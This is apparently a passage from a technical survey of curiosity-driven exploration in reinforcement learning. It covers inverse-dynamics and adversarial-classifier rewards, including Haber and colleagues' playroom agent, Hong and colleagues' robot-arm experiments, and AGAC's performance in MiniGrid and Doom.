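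Background sounds are harder to handle, and matching can do worse than naming on them. Suppose a beep occurs at random on one step in ten, regardless of what is on the screen, in an otherwise silent game. With Dean and colleagues' weighting, the best D is 0.17 for a beep and 0.64 for silence, so the agent earns an average of 0.58 per step even when the discriminator is fully trained. A network that had to name the sound would have an average loss of 0.33. Neither figure depends on what the agent does. The beep adds a similar amount of reward everywhere, plus random variation that can hide the reward from a real discovery. This fits the failures in Space Invaders and Beam Rider, and background music could cause the same problem.

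A noise that the agent can switch on is a different problem, because it gives the agent a reason to stay. One reviewer of Dean and colleagues' paper argued that the failures with repetitive sounds were another form of the "couch-potato" problem, in which an agent sits in front of a television showing random pictures. Another pointed out that in ordinary three-dimensional surroundings the source of a sound is often out of view, which could also introduce noise. The surroundings can help, since a view of a kitchen makes some sounds more likely than others even if the appliance is hidden, but the sound of a car passing outside would still be unpredictable.

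The authors' reply persuaded the reviewers that matching avoids some cases of the problem. Two raised their scores, while a third lowered theirs, saying it was still unclear how far the method solved the problem. All four supported publishing the paper by Dean and colleagues, provided that it would discuss the problem and the environments where the method fails. The calculations for the button and the beep support that mixed verdict, since the discriminator can ignore randomness only when the picture reveals it.

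### Mismatched senses in recent systems

Recent systems still compare senses, but most have replaced the true-or-swapped classifier. *What You Think is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text, as its agent. Before acting, the agent writes down what it expects to see. A small network called a projector translates the model's internal representation of that forecast into the same kind of vector that an image encoder produces from the next picture. Both vectors are scaled to length 1, and the reward is the squared distance between them times a weight β. The squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, so it can't exceed 4, unlike log-loss, which has no upper limit.

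Li and colleagues added this reward to the task's own rewards on five tasks, including puzzles, navigation and control of a robot arm. The overall score rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the task rewards were detailed, and from 0.76 to 0.80 when they were sparser. The gain was largest where exploration should matter most, in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The success rate there rose from 0.61 to 0.74 with sparser rewards. Performance peaked with β between 0.1 and 0.3, and at 0.5 too much curiosity distracted the agent from the task.

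Their agent also had the reverse of the noise problem, because the projector learned so quickly that the reward faded while the agent still had much to discover. Li and colleagues therefore reset the projector to random weights whenever its error stops changing. Each reset raises the error and makes familiar scenes rewarding again, and in their runs the success rate rose after each one. This deliberately breaks the premise that the classifier should keep what it has learned. It appears to help because the image encoder keeps its training, so the agent returns to familiar scenes with better perception. But a high reward just after a reset is no evidence that the agent has found something new.

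Touch can also be paired with sight. Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, mention earlier work that rewarded errors in predicting touch from sight, together with errors in visual prediction. They themselves reward ensemble disagreement about what the robot will feel. They argue that rewarding general uncertainty can lead a robot to wave its gripper through empty space, whereas rewarding uncertainty about touch leads it to objects. In simulation, over five runs per method, robots with the touch reward spent more of their time grasping, and those without it rarely engaged with the object. With four objects in the scene, robots rewarded for touch alone concentrated on about one. Adding disagreement about vision raised the effective number of objects to about two, although touch alone did slightly better on a later task of moving a single object.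 The choice of sense therefore affects what the agent explores, even when the reward is ensemble disagreement rather than prediction error.

In *CAVER* (2025), a real robot strikes objects to learn how their appearance relates to the sounds they make. It chooses to strike places that look unfamiliar, so it doesn't need to make a mistake about a sound before investigating it. The robot predicted sounds better with this strategy than with several others, and the resulting data let it classify materials with 87% accuracy.

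Shuffled frames can also provide labels automatically, since the program knows their original order. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) uses a model that puts shuffled frames back in order, and treats that order as a measure of progress on a task. Its agent earns reward when its behaviour looks like progress, whereas an agent built on Dean and colleagues' principle would earn reward when the model got the order wrong. The signal became less stable when the model ordered only one shuffle of the frames, so the system uses several.

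## What happens when an agent tries to make its past actions hard to infer?

The agent's own past actions can also serve as the classifier's labels. An inverse dynamics model works out the action from the situations before and after it. (A forward model goes the other way and predicts the next situation from the current one and the action.) If the agent has only a few actions to choose from, the inverse model is an ordinary classifier. The one that Pathak and colleagues trained has an output for each action and uses a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Its log-loss is

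loss = −ln q(a | s, s′)

where s is the situation before the action a, and s′ is the situation after it.

Pathak and colleagues kept this loss out of the reward, but it can also serve as the reward. Suppose a robot pushes a ball to the left and its camera shows the ball rolling left. A classifier trained on many such pushes might give the correct action a probability of 0.9, so the robot gets a reward of 0.105. If the robot instead pushes a cone, which topples and rolls in an arc, the classifier might give the correct action a probability of only 0.1, for a reward of 2.303. This reward is meant to make the robot look for effects whose causes the classifier can't yet identify, so that the classifier can learn to identify them.

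Inferring an action is also usually easier than predicting a whole image, which was one reason Haber and colleagues built their agent around an inverse model.

### A simulated playroom

Haber and colleagues put their agent in a 10-by-10-metre room inspired by the rooms where infants play. The agent is a sphere with a forward-facing camera. It can turn, move forwards or backwards, and apply forces and torques (twisting forces) to any object in view and within two metres. The room contains one or two objects from a set of 16, which has four variants each of a sphere, cube, cone and cylinder, all with the same mass and the same blue surface. With one object, an action consists of eight numbers: two for the agent's movement, three for the force and three for the torque.

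The inverse model predicts an action from images from before and after it and the agent's other actions around that time. It classifies each of the action's eight numbers as below −0.1, between −0.1 and 0.1, or above 0.1.

Haber and colleagues use a second network, the self-model, to forecast the inverse model's loss. Its input is the two latest images and a possible action. For each of the next T steps, it assigns probabilities to several ranges of loss. The losses that occur after the agent acts serve as its training labels, so the self-model is a classifier too. Schmidhuber's 1990 design also had an output that forecast the model's error, but it used the forecast to train a controller. Haber and colleagues' agent has no separate policy network and chooses its actions directly from the forecasts.

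At each step, the program draws 1,000 possible actions at random. The self-model gives each action a score σ(a), which is its expected bin value summed over the T steps, and the agent picks an action with probability

π(a) = exp(β σ(a)) / Σ exp(β σ(a′))

where the sum runs over the 1,000 candidates. The larger β is, the more consistently the agent picks actions with high scores. With β at 1, an action with a score of 4 is about 20 times as likely as one with a score of 1.

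The choice of bins strongly affects what the agent does. The experiments with one object use only two bins, split at a loss of 0.28. The score is then effectively the number of coming steps on which the self-model predicts a loss above 0.28, so a loss of 0.3 counts as much as a loss of 5. Haber and colleagues disclose that they "tuned for object attention" when they set this boundary. Early in training, it lay above almost all the losses from the agent's own movement and below almost all the losses from playing with an object, so the agent's interest in objects results partly from where they set the boundary.

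### From moving around to playing with objects

At first, the curious agent behaves much like one that acts at random, mostly moving around. The inverse model's loss falls as it learns to recognise turns and forward movement. The loss then rises again because the agent starts seeking out objects, and forces on objects are harder to infer. When there are two objects and the self-model forecasts 40 steps ahead, the agent later gathers both objects and plays with them together, which raises the loss further. Agents whose self-model forecast only five steps ahead never reached this stage.

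Haber and colleagues compared the curious agent with one that had the same inverse model but acted at random. They also ran both agents with a frozen encoder, so the layers that turn images into features kept their random starting weights and only the later layers of the inverse model could learn.

| | Random actions | Curious | Random actions, frozen encoder | Curious, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
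| Frames with object play | 0.4% | 61.1% | 0.5% | 47.9% |
| Force accuracy, hard cases | 42.1% | 51.1% | 20.8% | 33.1% |
| Torque accuracy, hard cases | 41.3% | 43.2% | 20.9% | 32.1% |
| Object recognition | 12.3% | 28.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% |

Object play means that an object was in view and within reach. The hard cases are test examples in which this was true just before the action. They came from an agent acting at random, so they were not just more of the data the curious agent had collected. For the recognition test, Haber and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the networks' internal features to identify which of the 16 shapes was in view. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

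The agents differ by far the most in object play. In 10,000 frames, the random agent would have an object in play in about 40, and the curious agent in about 6,110. The extra examples made the inverse model better at inferring forces and gave the networks more useful visual features, but they barely helped with torque. Curious agents trained with two objects did even better at recognition, scoring 39.7% compared with 16.1% for random agents.

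The inverse model also kept what it had learned earlier. In easy cases that involved no object, it classified forward and backward movement correctly 95.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the random agent's model, even though the curious agent had spent much less time just moving around.

Freezing the encoder separates an agent's ability to collect useful data from its ability to learn from it. The curious agent with a frozen encoder still spent nearly half its frames playing with objects, so even a poor classifier can lead an agent to objects if its loss is higher around them. But this agent's inverse model inferred forces less accurately than the trainable model of an agent that hardly ever touched an object. Good data helped whether the encoder was frozen or trainable, but learning features from the data helped more.

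These results support the self-improvement argument up to the point where the classifier gets better, but they are weaker evidence that the agent then loses interest and moves on. In the main experiments, the loss rose when the agent turned to objects, and Haber and colleagues did not train long enough to see whether it would fall again. When they halved the room size and the agent's maximum speed, the agent went through the same stages about four times as fast, and the loss did eventually dip. The agent also gathered a second object, which fits the idea that it moves on to harder things, but it did so only with the long forecasts.

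Random action is also a weak comparison, since it produces almost no object play. A hand-written rule that sent the agent to the nearest object would have produced plenty. The experiment shows that the reward can lead the agent to useful data without such a rule, but not that this data is better than what the rule would produce. Haber and colleagues also compared their agent with one that sought out errors in predicting the next image's features, as in Pathak and colleagues' approach. This second agent played with objects in 12.8% of frames, inferred forces correctly in 45.1% of hard cases and recognised 18.7% of objects. It was slightly better than the first agent at detecting whether an object was present.

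### The object that doesn't move

Haber and colleagues identified a case in which the argument fails. When the agent presses an object straight down into the floor, the object doesn't move, however hard the agent presses. The images before and after are the same, so no classifier can infer the force from them.

Information theory gives the size of the problem. The lowest average loss that any inverse model can reach is

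H(a | s, s′) = H(a | s) − I(a ; s′ | s)

H(a | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in situation s, and I(a ; s′ | s) is the information that the outcome gives about that choice. If every sideways push moves the object differently, the action can be inferred exactly from the outcome, so the two terms are equal and the loss can fall to zero. If the object stays put whatever the agent does, the outcome gives no information about the action, and the loss cannot fall below H(a | s).

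For example, suppose the agent sometimes presses firmly, which puts the vertical force in the class below −0.1, and sometimes barely touches the object, which puts the force in the middle class. The object stays still either way. If the agent does each half the time, the average loss on that component can't fall below 0.693. If it always presses firmly, the classifier learns to predict this and the loss goes to zero.

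The irreducible error here comes from the agent, whereas the coin in the three-state example was part of the environment. The environment can be completely deterministic and the agent can still create its own coin, simply by varying an action that has no visible effect. The reward encourages this, because once the classifier leans towards a firm press, a light touch earns more. (With nothing to learn from the outcome, the classifier can only predict the action from the situation, which is what some other methods have it do before the agent acts.)

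An agent like this one draws its actions from a probability distribution, so its choices are always partly random. Its actions could also be hard to infer when it twists an object. For example, spinning a plain ball on the spot doesn't change the picture. That may partly explain why curiosity raised torque accuracy by only about two percentage points, though the accuracies alone aren't enough to distinguish irreducible error from slow learning.

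Ordinary noise is less of a problem for an inverse model. A television that shows random pictures makes the next image impossible to predict, but the agent's turn to the left still shifts the rest of the view, so the classifier can infer the turn. *Exploratory State Representation Learning* (2021) uses this property in its reward, which the agent earns when an inverse model fails to recover the action from estimated states. A forward model estimates each next state from the current state and the action. The paper argues that randomness alone won't attract the agent, because the forward model ignores it and the inverse model can still recover the action. But this argument doesn't cover the pressed object. The forward model would correctly predict that the object stays still under any force, and the inverse model still couldn't tell the forces apart.

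Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, tested the claim about noise in simple grid worlds. They added up to four floor tiles whose colours changed after every action. The forward model got worse as they added tiles, while the inverse model's accuracy hardly changed. They also analysed a simplified case in which the environment follows linear rules with bell-curve noise. In that case, the ratio of the forward model's expected error to the inverse model's is at least

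[(dₛ + dₐ) / 2d_z] · [dₛ / dₐ] · [σₛ / (λσₐ)]² · (a factor for sample size)

Here dₛ is the number of values that describe the scene, dₐ is the number that describe the action, and d_z is the number of scene values that the inverse model needs. When dₛ = 100, dₐ = 4 and d_z = 5, the first two brackets multiply to 260, which strongly favours the inverse model. The term σₛ is the noise in the environment, σₐ is the ambiguity left when recovering the action, and λ is the largest factor by which an error in the action can grow when converted into an error in the scene. More noise increases the inverse model's advantage, but doubling the ambiguity cuts the bound to a quarter. The coloured tiles increased only the noise, while pressing an object into the floor increases only the ambiguity.

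Haber and colleagues expected to need a better way to handle unlearnable cases and suggested rewarding learning progress. Kim, Sano, Haber and colleagues later did this in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020), with an agent that watches other moving agents.

### Aiming for moderate difficulty

Hong, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Active Exploration for Inverse Dynamics Model Learning*, wanted a good inverse model for its own sake. Given a desired sequence of states, for example from a demonstration, such a model can control a robot by working out at each step which action should take the robot from its current state to the next one in the sequence.

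Their robots have continuous actions, so the inverse model outputs a best guess â instead of probabilities, and the agent's reward is the model's squared error:

r = β ‖a − â‖²

This is a close relative of a misclassification reward, and Hong and colleagues note that cross-entropy, the average log-loss, could replace it if the actions were discrete. Their training loop works as follows:

1. The agent acts in attempts of 50 steps and saves each state, action and next state in two stores.
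2. Every 2,050 steps, the program runs the inverse model on the contents of one store, uses its errors as rewards to update the policy with proximal policy optimisation, and then empties that store.
3. After each attempt, the inverse model trains on examples drawn at random from the other store, which keeps everything the agent has collected.

Because the inverse model keeps training on old examples, it is less likely to forget them when the agent moves on.

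Hong and colleagues then changed the reward to keep the agent from collecting examples that were too hard. If L is the inverse model's loss, the new reward is

r = −|L − δ|

where δ is a target that the designer sets, 1.5 in most of their experiments. The agent earns −1 if the loss is 0.5, 0 if it is 1.5, and −2.5 if it is 4. The reward is therefore highest for examples of moderate difficulty, and the agent loses as much for an example that is too easy as for one that is equally far above the target.

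### Five tasks for robot arms and hands

Hong and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with 20 runs per method. They gave each inverse model the states from an expert's successful attempt, without the actions, and measured how often it guided the robot to the same final state.

They compared their agent with three other self-directed methods: acting at random, adding noise to the policy's parameters, and seeking out a forward model's errors, as Pathak and colleagues do. They also trained a fifth inverse model directly on expert demonstrations, which a self-directed agent doesn't have.

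| Task | What the robot must do | Result for the agent of Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| FetchReach | Move its gripper to a point | Success rate of 1.0, as for every method |
| FetchPush | Push an object to a target | Similar to demonstrations and better than the other self-directed methods |
| FetchPickAndPlace | Grasp an object and lift it to a target | Better than the other self-directed methods |
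| FetchSlide | Slide an object to a target | Failed, as did every method |
| HandReach | Move a robotic hand into a given pose | Success rate of about 0.4, against about 0.2 for the other self-directed methods |

The agent's behaviour developed rather like the playroom agent's. It first acted more or less at random, then concentrated on pushing the object instead of swinging the arm through the air. The agent that sought out forward-model errors began by stretching the arm into many poses but soon settled on one. Its forward model then predicted well, the reward faded, and the inverse model stopped improving. On FetchPush and FetchSlide, this agent did worse than random action. Experience that is new to a forward model evidently doesn't always help an inverse model learn.

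When Hong and colleagues trained the HandReach agent only on its own data, the early errors were so large that the inverse model failed to learn. They therefore gave it 30,000 examples from random actions first, as they did for the other two exploration methods. Even then, demonstrations gave much better results. The hand has many joints, and the self-directed agents covered only a small part of its range, so their inverse models learned only simple poses. According to the self-improvement argument, the classifier should end up accurate everywhere the agent can go, but on this task it fell far short of that.

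FetchSlide was too hard for every method, even with expert demonstrations, so the results don't show which way of exploring is better. Hong and colleagues blame unobserved influences, since the object's movement depends on friction as well as on the push. If friction affects the result but is missing from the model's input, it adds irreducible error. The robot also can't correct a slightly wrong push once the object has left the gripper.

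### Why the hardest examples did harm

The most important experiment for the self-improvement argument compared the target-difficulty reward with the raw error. The inverse models trained with each reward did equally well for about the first 10,000 examples, but then the raw-error one got drastically worse. The raw-error agent was finding examples with much higher losses than random action did, as the basic argument requires, but training on them damaged the model when it should have improved it.

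Hong and colleagues explain that very hard examples make training unstable by producing large gradients, which determine how a network's weights change. A true classifier may be less sensitive to this. With squared error, the gradient with respect to the model's guess grows in proportion to the error. With log-loss and a softmax, the gradient with respect to the correct action's score has size 1 − q, where q is the probability the classifier gives that action, so it can't exceed 1 however wrong the classifier is. But hard examples can also do harm by crowding out ordinary ones, and log-loss would not prevent that.

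Setting the target at extreme values also lowered success on most tasks. With a target of 100, the reward for any loss below 100 equals the loss minus a constant, so the agent again seeks the largest errors. With a target of 0, the reward is the negative of the loss, so the agent collects the easiest examples it can find.

A moderate target steers the agent away from irreducible error only when that error produces losses far from the target. If some action always leaves the inverse model with a loss close to the target of 1.5, the agent earns close to the maximum reward for repeating it forever.

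The playroom agent did not collapse in the same way, but its designers had also limited the reward. With its two bins, the self-model gives no extra credit for losses above 0.28, and with two objects the highest boundary is 0.59. The best results in both projects therefore come from agents that had little or no incentive to seek the largest possible error. These results are evidence that collecting data where an inverse model is moderately wrong helps, which is a weaker claim than the original argument.

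### Inverse models in recent robotics

Rewarding squared error also encourages the agent to take larger actions, a side effect that recent work on robots tries to avoid. If an inverse model's guesses are typically off by 40%, an action of size 0.5 produces a squared error of 0.04 and an action of size 1 produces 0.16, so the agent can quadruple its reward by doubling the size of its action. A classifier with a few classes is less vulnerable to this, because actions of size 0.2 and 1 can have the same label.

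For this reason, Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*, trained an ensemble of inverse models for walking robots and rewarded the agent where the models disagreed, with small penalties for violent movement. They expected that rewarding the error of a single inverse model would produce large, jittery movements. The models receive a history of joint movements and other body readings, because a single moment doesn't reveal the terrain or which feet are touching the ground.

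Fan and colleagues then trained a separate inverse model for each of three robots, using 7 million examples per robot. They used each model's weights as the starting point for learning tasks with the same robot, nine tasks in all across the three robots. On average, the pretrained network needed 36.2% fewer training rounds to reach a set level than the same network starting from random weights, and it ended up 4.3% better. A smaller standard network was also 9.5% faster and 1.0% better than the randomly initialized one, so the gain over normal practice is smaller. Pretraining on 70,000 examples or fewer did worse than random weights. These tests show that a well-trained inverse model is useful for learning to walk. They don't show how much the exploration method contributed, because they didn't include a comparison between disagreement and other exploration rewards.

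Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, found the same bias towards large actions when they rewarded a forward model's prediction errors. Their simulated robot arm earns reward for images it can't reconstruct well and for movements whose results it can't predict. To correct the bias, they trained another small network to forecast the usual prediction error for a given situation and action. If the forecast is b and the actual error is e, the prediction reward is ln(e/b), or zero if e is smaller than b. An error twice as large as expected then earns 0.693, whether the movement was large or small. Compared with rewarding reconstruction error alone, adding the raw prediction error to the reward reduced the final image reconstruction error by 6.8%, and adding the corrected version reduced it by 14.5%.

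Liu and colleagues use an inverse model to find a forward model's mistakes. A network trained on videos proposes several plausible future states, and the inverse model infers an action that should lead to each. The forward model then predicts the state that each action would produce. The agent takes the action whose predicted state differs most from the proposed one, and the inverse and forward models train on the result. This method makes sense only if the inverse model is usually more reliable than the forward model.

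Across nine simulated tasks, this method needed about half as much data as existing ones, and policies trained with the resulting forward models did about 22% better. In the grid worlds, it also beat choosing examples by learning progress or by the forward model's own uncertainty. For much of this comparison, Liu and colleagues had each method pick examples from recorded behaviour. This is closer to active learning than to exploration, because the agent didn't have to reach the examples itself.

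The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes other uses for inverse models, such as adding action labels to unlabeled videos so that robots can learn by imitation, and filtering out visual details unrelated to the agent's actions. It also notes that many effective world models don't use inverse models.

Some researchers avoid rewarding model error on real robots. *PlayWorld* (2026) says that, in principle, it would be ideal to collect the data that most reduces a model's uncertainty, but warns that a reward from a constantly changing model can be unstable. Engineers would have to update the model frequently, and the changing reward would make the robot harder to monitor and keep safe. Its robots instead collect varied play while staying close to the actions their existing policy would produce. *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) trains its inverse model on movements that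 a program generates by fixed rules. The robot gets no reward when the model misidentifies an action, so it has no reason to press an object into the floor, but the rules can't adapt to what the model still has to learn.

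## What happens when an agent tries to make its next action hard to predict?

A classifier can guess an agent's action from the current situation alone, without seeing the outcome as an inverse dynamics model does. The agent can then earn a bonus for taking an action the classifier did not predict. *Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic* (Flet-Berliac, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent built on this principle, called AGAC.

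In AGAC, the label is the action the agent chooses, so each label's true probability is the probability the policy gives to that action. AGAC can therefore subtract the entropy exactly. Achiam and Sastry had to leave it out of their calculation because their agent did not have access to the true probabilities.

### Three changes to an actor-critic agent

An actor-critic agent trains two networks. The actor is the policy π. The critic estimates V(s), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from situation s onwards. If Q(s, a) is the total it can expect after taking a particular action a there, the advantage of that action is

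A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the agent's expected total reward is 0.5 on average and 0.7 after opening a door, the advantage of opening the door is 0.2. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues add a third network, which they call the adversary. It is a classifier that gives each action a probability q(a | s). The three networks then train as follows:

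- actor: minimise the average of −A′ ln π(a | s) − α H(s), where A′ = A + c [ln π(a | s) − ln q(a | s)]
- critic: minimise the average of [V(s) − V̂(s) − c D(s)]²
- adversary: minimise the average of D(s)

Here H(s) is the entropy of the policy's choice in situation s, V̂(s) is the critic's usual training target, and c and α are weights. D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the adversary's forecast, Σ π ln(π / q) over the actions. In the experiments, the actor's loss has the form used in proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can move the policy.

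The changed critic learns to predict the typical bonus in each situation, and the advantage subtracts the critic's estimate. The bonus therefore raises an action's advantage only if the adversary predicted that action worse than it predicts the agent's average action in that situation.

Minimising D(s) amounts to ordinary classifier training, except that the adversary learns from the policy's probabilities for all actions instead of just the action taken.

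### Why acting at random does not pay

The term −ln q(a | s) in the bonus is the adversary's log-loss on the agent's action, and its average is H(s) + D(s). The other term, ln π(a | s), averages −H(s), so the entropies cancel and the average bonus is D(s).

Suppose an agent can go left or right. The table compares the raw log-loss with the corrected bonus, leaving out the weight c.

| Policy (left / right) | Adversary's forecast | Average log-loss | Policy's entropy | Average bonus |
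|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 2.083 | 0.325 | 1.758 |

In the first two rows, the adversary has learned the policy's action probabilities. If the policy goes left with probability p, the average log-loss is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, so an agent rewarded with the raw log-loss would do best by choosing its direction with a coin flip forever. The corrected bonus is p ln(p/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p)), which is zero for every p.

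An agent that acts at random can still earn reward while the adversary is out of date, as in the third row. But an agent that switches to the opposite habit, as in the fourth row, earns more than three times as much.

Correcting the bonus in this way favours policies with little randomness, which is usually undesirable in reinforcement learning, as Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. For example, if the forecast gives each of two actions a probability of 0.5, maximising the divergence means always taking the same action. In AGAC, the separate entropy term α H(s) favours more random policies.

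Zhou and colleagues use the raw log-loss instead, but measure it against finished policies from earlier training runs, which no longer change. If the forecast stays at 0.9 / 0.1, the average log-loss is 0.105p + 2.303(1 − p), and the agent maximises it by always going right. Coin flipping becomes the best strategy only when the classifier keeps updating to match the policy. Zhou and colleagues also argue that fixed references are more stable and keep training from cycling.

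### Close to the current policy, far from older ones

Flet-Berliac and colleagues analyse a simplified version of their method based on policy iteration, in which the program works out Q for the current policy πₖ and then finds the best new policy π. With the bonus and the entropy term, the new policy maximises the average of

Q(s, a) + c [ln πₖ(a | s) − ln q(a | s)] − α ln π(a | s)

Adding and subtracting c ln π(a | s) turns this into four terms:

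(average Q) − c D(π ‖ πₖ) + c D(π ‖ q) + α H(π)

The first term favours actions that lead to reward. The second keeps the new policy close to the current one, and the third drives it away from the adversary's forecast. Because the adversary learns slowly, its forecast resembles a mixture of earlier policies. The last term keeps some randomness. The solution is

πₖ₊₁ ∝ (πₖ / q)^(c/α) · exp(Q / α)

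where ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be scaled to sum to 1.

Suppose left and right lead to equal task rewards and c equals α. The policy used to go left with probability 0.8 and now does so with probability 0.6, but the adversary still predicts 0.8. The ratio πₖ / q is 0.75 for left and 2 for right, so the next policy goes left with probability 0.75/2.75, or 0.27. The policy was already shifting toward right, and the bonus has pushed it further that way. If the adversary had predicted 0.6, both ratios would be 1 and only the entropy term would have any effect, so the next policy would choose each action with probability 0.5.

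The analysis also connects AGAC to a plain misclassification reward. If the adversary never changed and c equalled α, AGAC would add c times the raw log-loss to the task's reward while keeping each policy close to the previous one. Real AGAC agents use neural networks and estimated rewards, so they follow these formulas only roughly.

### A slow adversary and a shrinking bonus

The adversary's learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is 0.3 times the actor's. Flet-Berliac and colleagues chose a slower adversary so that the agent would not have to adapt constantly or concentrate on fooling it. The example suggests that a slower adversary also preserves the bonus, which would almost disappear if the adversary caught up after every update.

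A stability test on a grid-world task of medium difficulty varied the ratio of the learning rates from 0.2 to 0.4 and c from 0.00034 to 0.00046. Moving away from the best settings slowed training, and the results were more sensitive to c than to the ratio. But every value of c tested was within 15% of the standard 0.0004, so the test doesn't show what happens when c is far from that value.

The program also lowers c steadily during training. Flet-Berliac and colleagues explain that the bonus mainly helps before the agent has found the task's reward, and that later it could keep the agent exploring when it should be solving the task.

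Such a schedule matters more here than for most exploration rewards. In a task with 12 rooms, AGAC's average intrinsic reward stayed high while the rival methods' rewards faded. Flet-Berliac and colleagues count this as a strength, but under the self-improvement argument, the reward should fall as the classifier learns. AGAC's bonus keeps changing the policy that its classifier is learning about, so the classifier may never finish learning.

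### A maze without visit counts

In the clearest test of the bonus, the agent started 270 steps from the goal in the nine-room Doom maze. The table shows the average return (total task reward per attempt) after different amounts of training.

| Method | 2 million steps | 4 million | 6 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGAC | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| RIDE | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Curiosity method of Pathak and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
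| Random network distillation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RIDE rewards actions that change the agent's learned representation of its surroundings, and also uses counts of how often the agent has visited each situation. AGAC had no such counts in this experiment, so the adversary's bonus was its only exploration bonus. A method based on counts alone scored zero throughout, as did AMIGo, in which a teacher network sets goals for the agent. AMIGo's failure surprised Flet-Berliac and colleagues, who note that other researchers had similar trouble with its published code.

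This is good evidence that the bonus can speed up exploration, but it comes from a single maze with a fixed layout. The two best rivals also reached the same score as AGAC, only more slowly.

### How much did the visit counts contribute?

Flet-Berliac and colleagues then used MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with a new layout in every episode, or attempt. The agent sees only a 7-by-7 square in front of it. In some tasks it must pass through a series of rooms, and in others it must find hidden keys or move balls that block doors.

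AGAC's final scores on six tasks ranged from 0.52 to 0.95. RIDE scored above zero on two of them (0.19 and 0.40), as did AMIGo (0.54 and 0.20). The other methods scored at or near zero. On two even harder tasks, only AGAC found any reward.

In all the MiniGrid experiments, however, the agent also received a bonus based on episodic visit counts. This bonus is proportional to 1/√N, as in ordinary counting, but N includes only visits made during the current episode. It encourages the agent to keep moving to new places, whether or not its actions are hard to predict.

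Two groups later removed the counts. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, found that AGAC, RIDE and NovelD all failed to learn in MiniGrid without counts. Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions*, reimplemented AGAC and tuned its settings. Without counts, it succeeded on only one of six tasks, and the rival methods did about as well on that task. Adding counts let it solve the harder tasks too. Counts alone were enough to solve two tasks, one with seven rooms and one with twelve.

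The count-based method in the original comparison counted visits over the whole of training, so its zeros don't necessarily contradict this. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared that kind of counting with counting within each episode, using a series of rooms with walls of lava. When the map was always the same, counting over the whole of training gave an average reward of 0.99, and counting within each episode gave 0.83. When every episode had a new map, counting over the whole of training gave 0.00, and counting within each episode gave 0.87. Counting over the whole of training discourages an agent from visiting the top-left corner of a new map if it has often visited that corner in earlier maps, even though the maps are different.

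AGAC's success in MiniGrid is therefore weak evidence that the adversary helps. Ramesh and colleagues report results for counts alone only on the tasks with rooms, so the adversary may still help on the tasks with keys and obstacles.

The same problem affects the test without any task reward. Flet-Berliac and colleagues hid the goal in a ten-room task and trained the agent for 10 million steps on its intrinsic reward alone. It reached the goal in about 15% of episodes, while a random agent never did. When the maze stayed the same, AGAC reached the tenth room and RIDE only the fifth. AGAC's routes also changed from one update to the next, and in one episode it went to the fourth room and stayed there. The counts could account for much of the coverage, though the changing routes are what one would expect from the adversary.

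Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu also tested whether AGAC's divergence could improve a more advanced episodic bonus, which rewards situations whose learned features differ from those seen earlier in the episode. Across 16 tasks based on the video game NetHack, adding the divergence did not meaningfully improve it. Adding the bonus from random network distillation or NovelD did not help either. Multiplying the episodic bonus by one of those two produced a large gain, but the researchers report no such gain for AGAC.

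### Do new actions lead to new situations?

AGAC's bonus depends on the policy and the adversary's forecast, not directly on what the environment does next. So an agent choosing between two buttons that do the same thing can earn as large a bonus as one choosing between two doors to different rooms.

In the Doom maze, new actions probably did lead to new places. Most actions there move or turn the agent, and a change to the policy affects what the agent does at every similar-looking spot. Such a change can send the agent consistently down a different corridor, whereas random steps tend to cancel out.

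Ramesh and colleagues tested AGAC in an environment where most differences between actions have no lasting effect. Their "diabolical lock" has 100 columns, with ten actions available at each. One action keeps the agent on the path to a large reward, and the other nine drop it into a row it cannot leave, where every action has the same result. After 20 million steps, AGAC had advanced 6 columns on average, compared with 46 for random network distillation. Their own method, which rewards errors and disagreement in predictions about the longer-term future, reached the end in every run. This fits the worry about actions without consequences, since an agent stuck in that row can still make its actions hard to predict.

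*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the underlying problem with an agent that crosses a 5-by-5 grid from one corner to the opposite one. Two of its possible routes stay near the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two diagonal routes is infinite, because each policy gives zero probability to actions that the other takes. It is also infinite between a diagonal route and the edge route, so it cannot show that the two diagonal routes are more alike. A measure based on the distance between the squares visited gives 5.7 for the two diagonal routes and 11.3 for a diagonal route and the edge route.

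They found the same problem in a football simulator, where a team can get a high diversity score without changing its play if one idle player far from the ball issues random commands.

A small difference in actions can also have large consequences. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) describes two policies that choose almost the same actions, but one never gets through a doorway to the other side of the world. A measure based on actions rates them as very similar.

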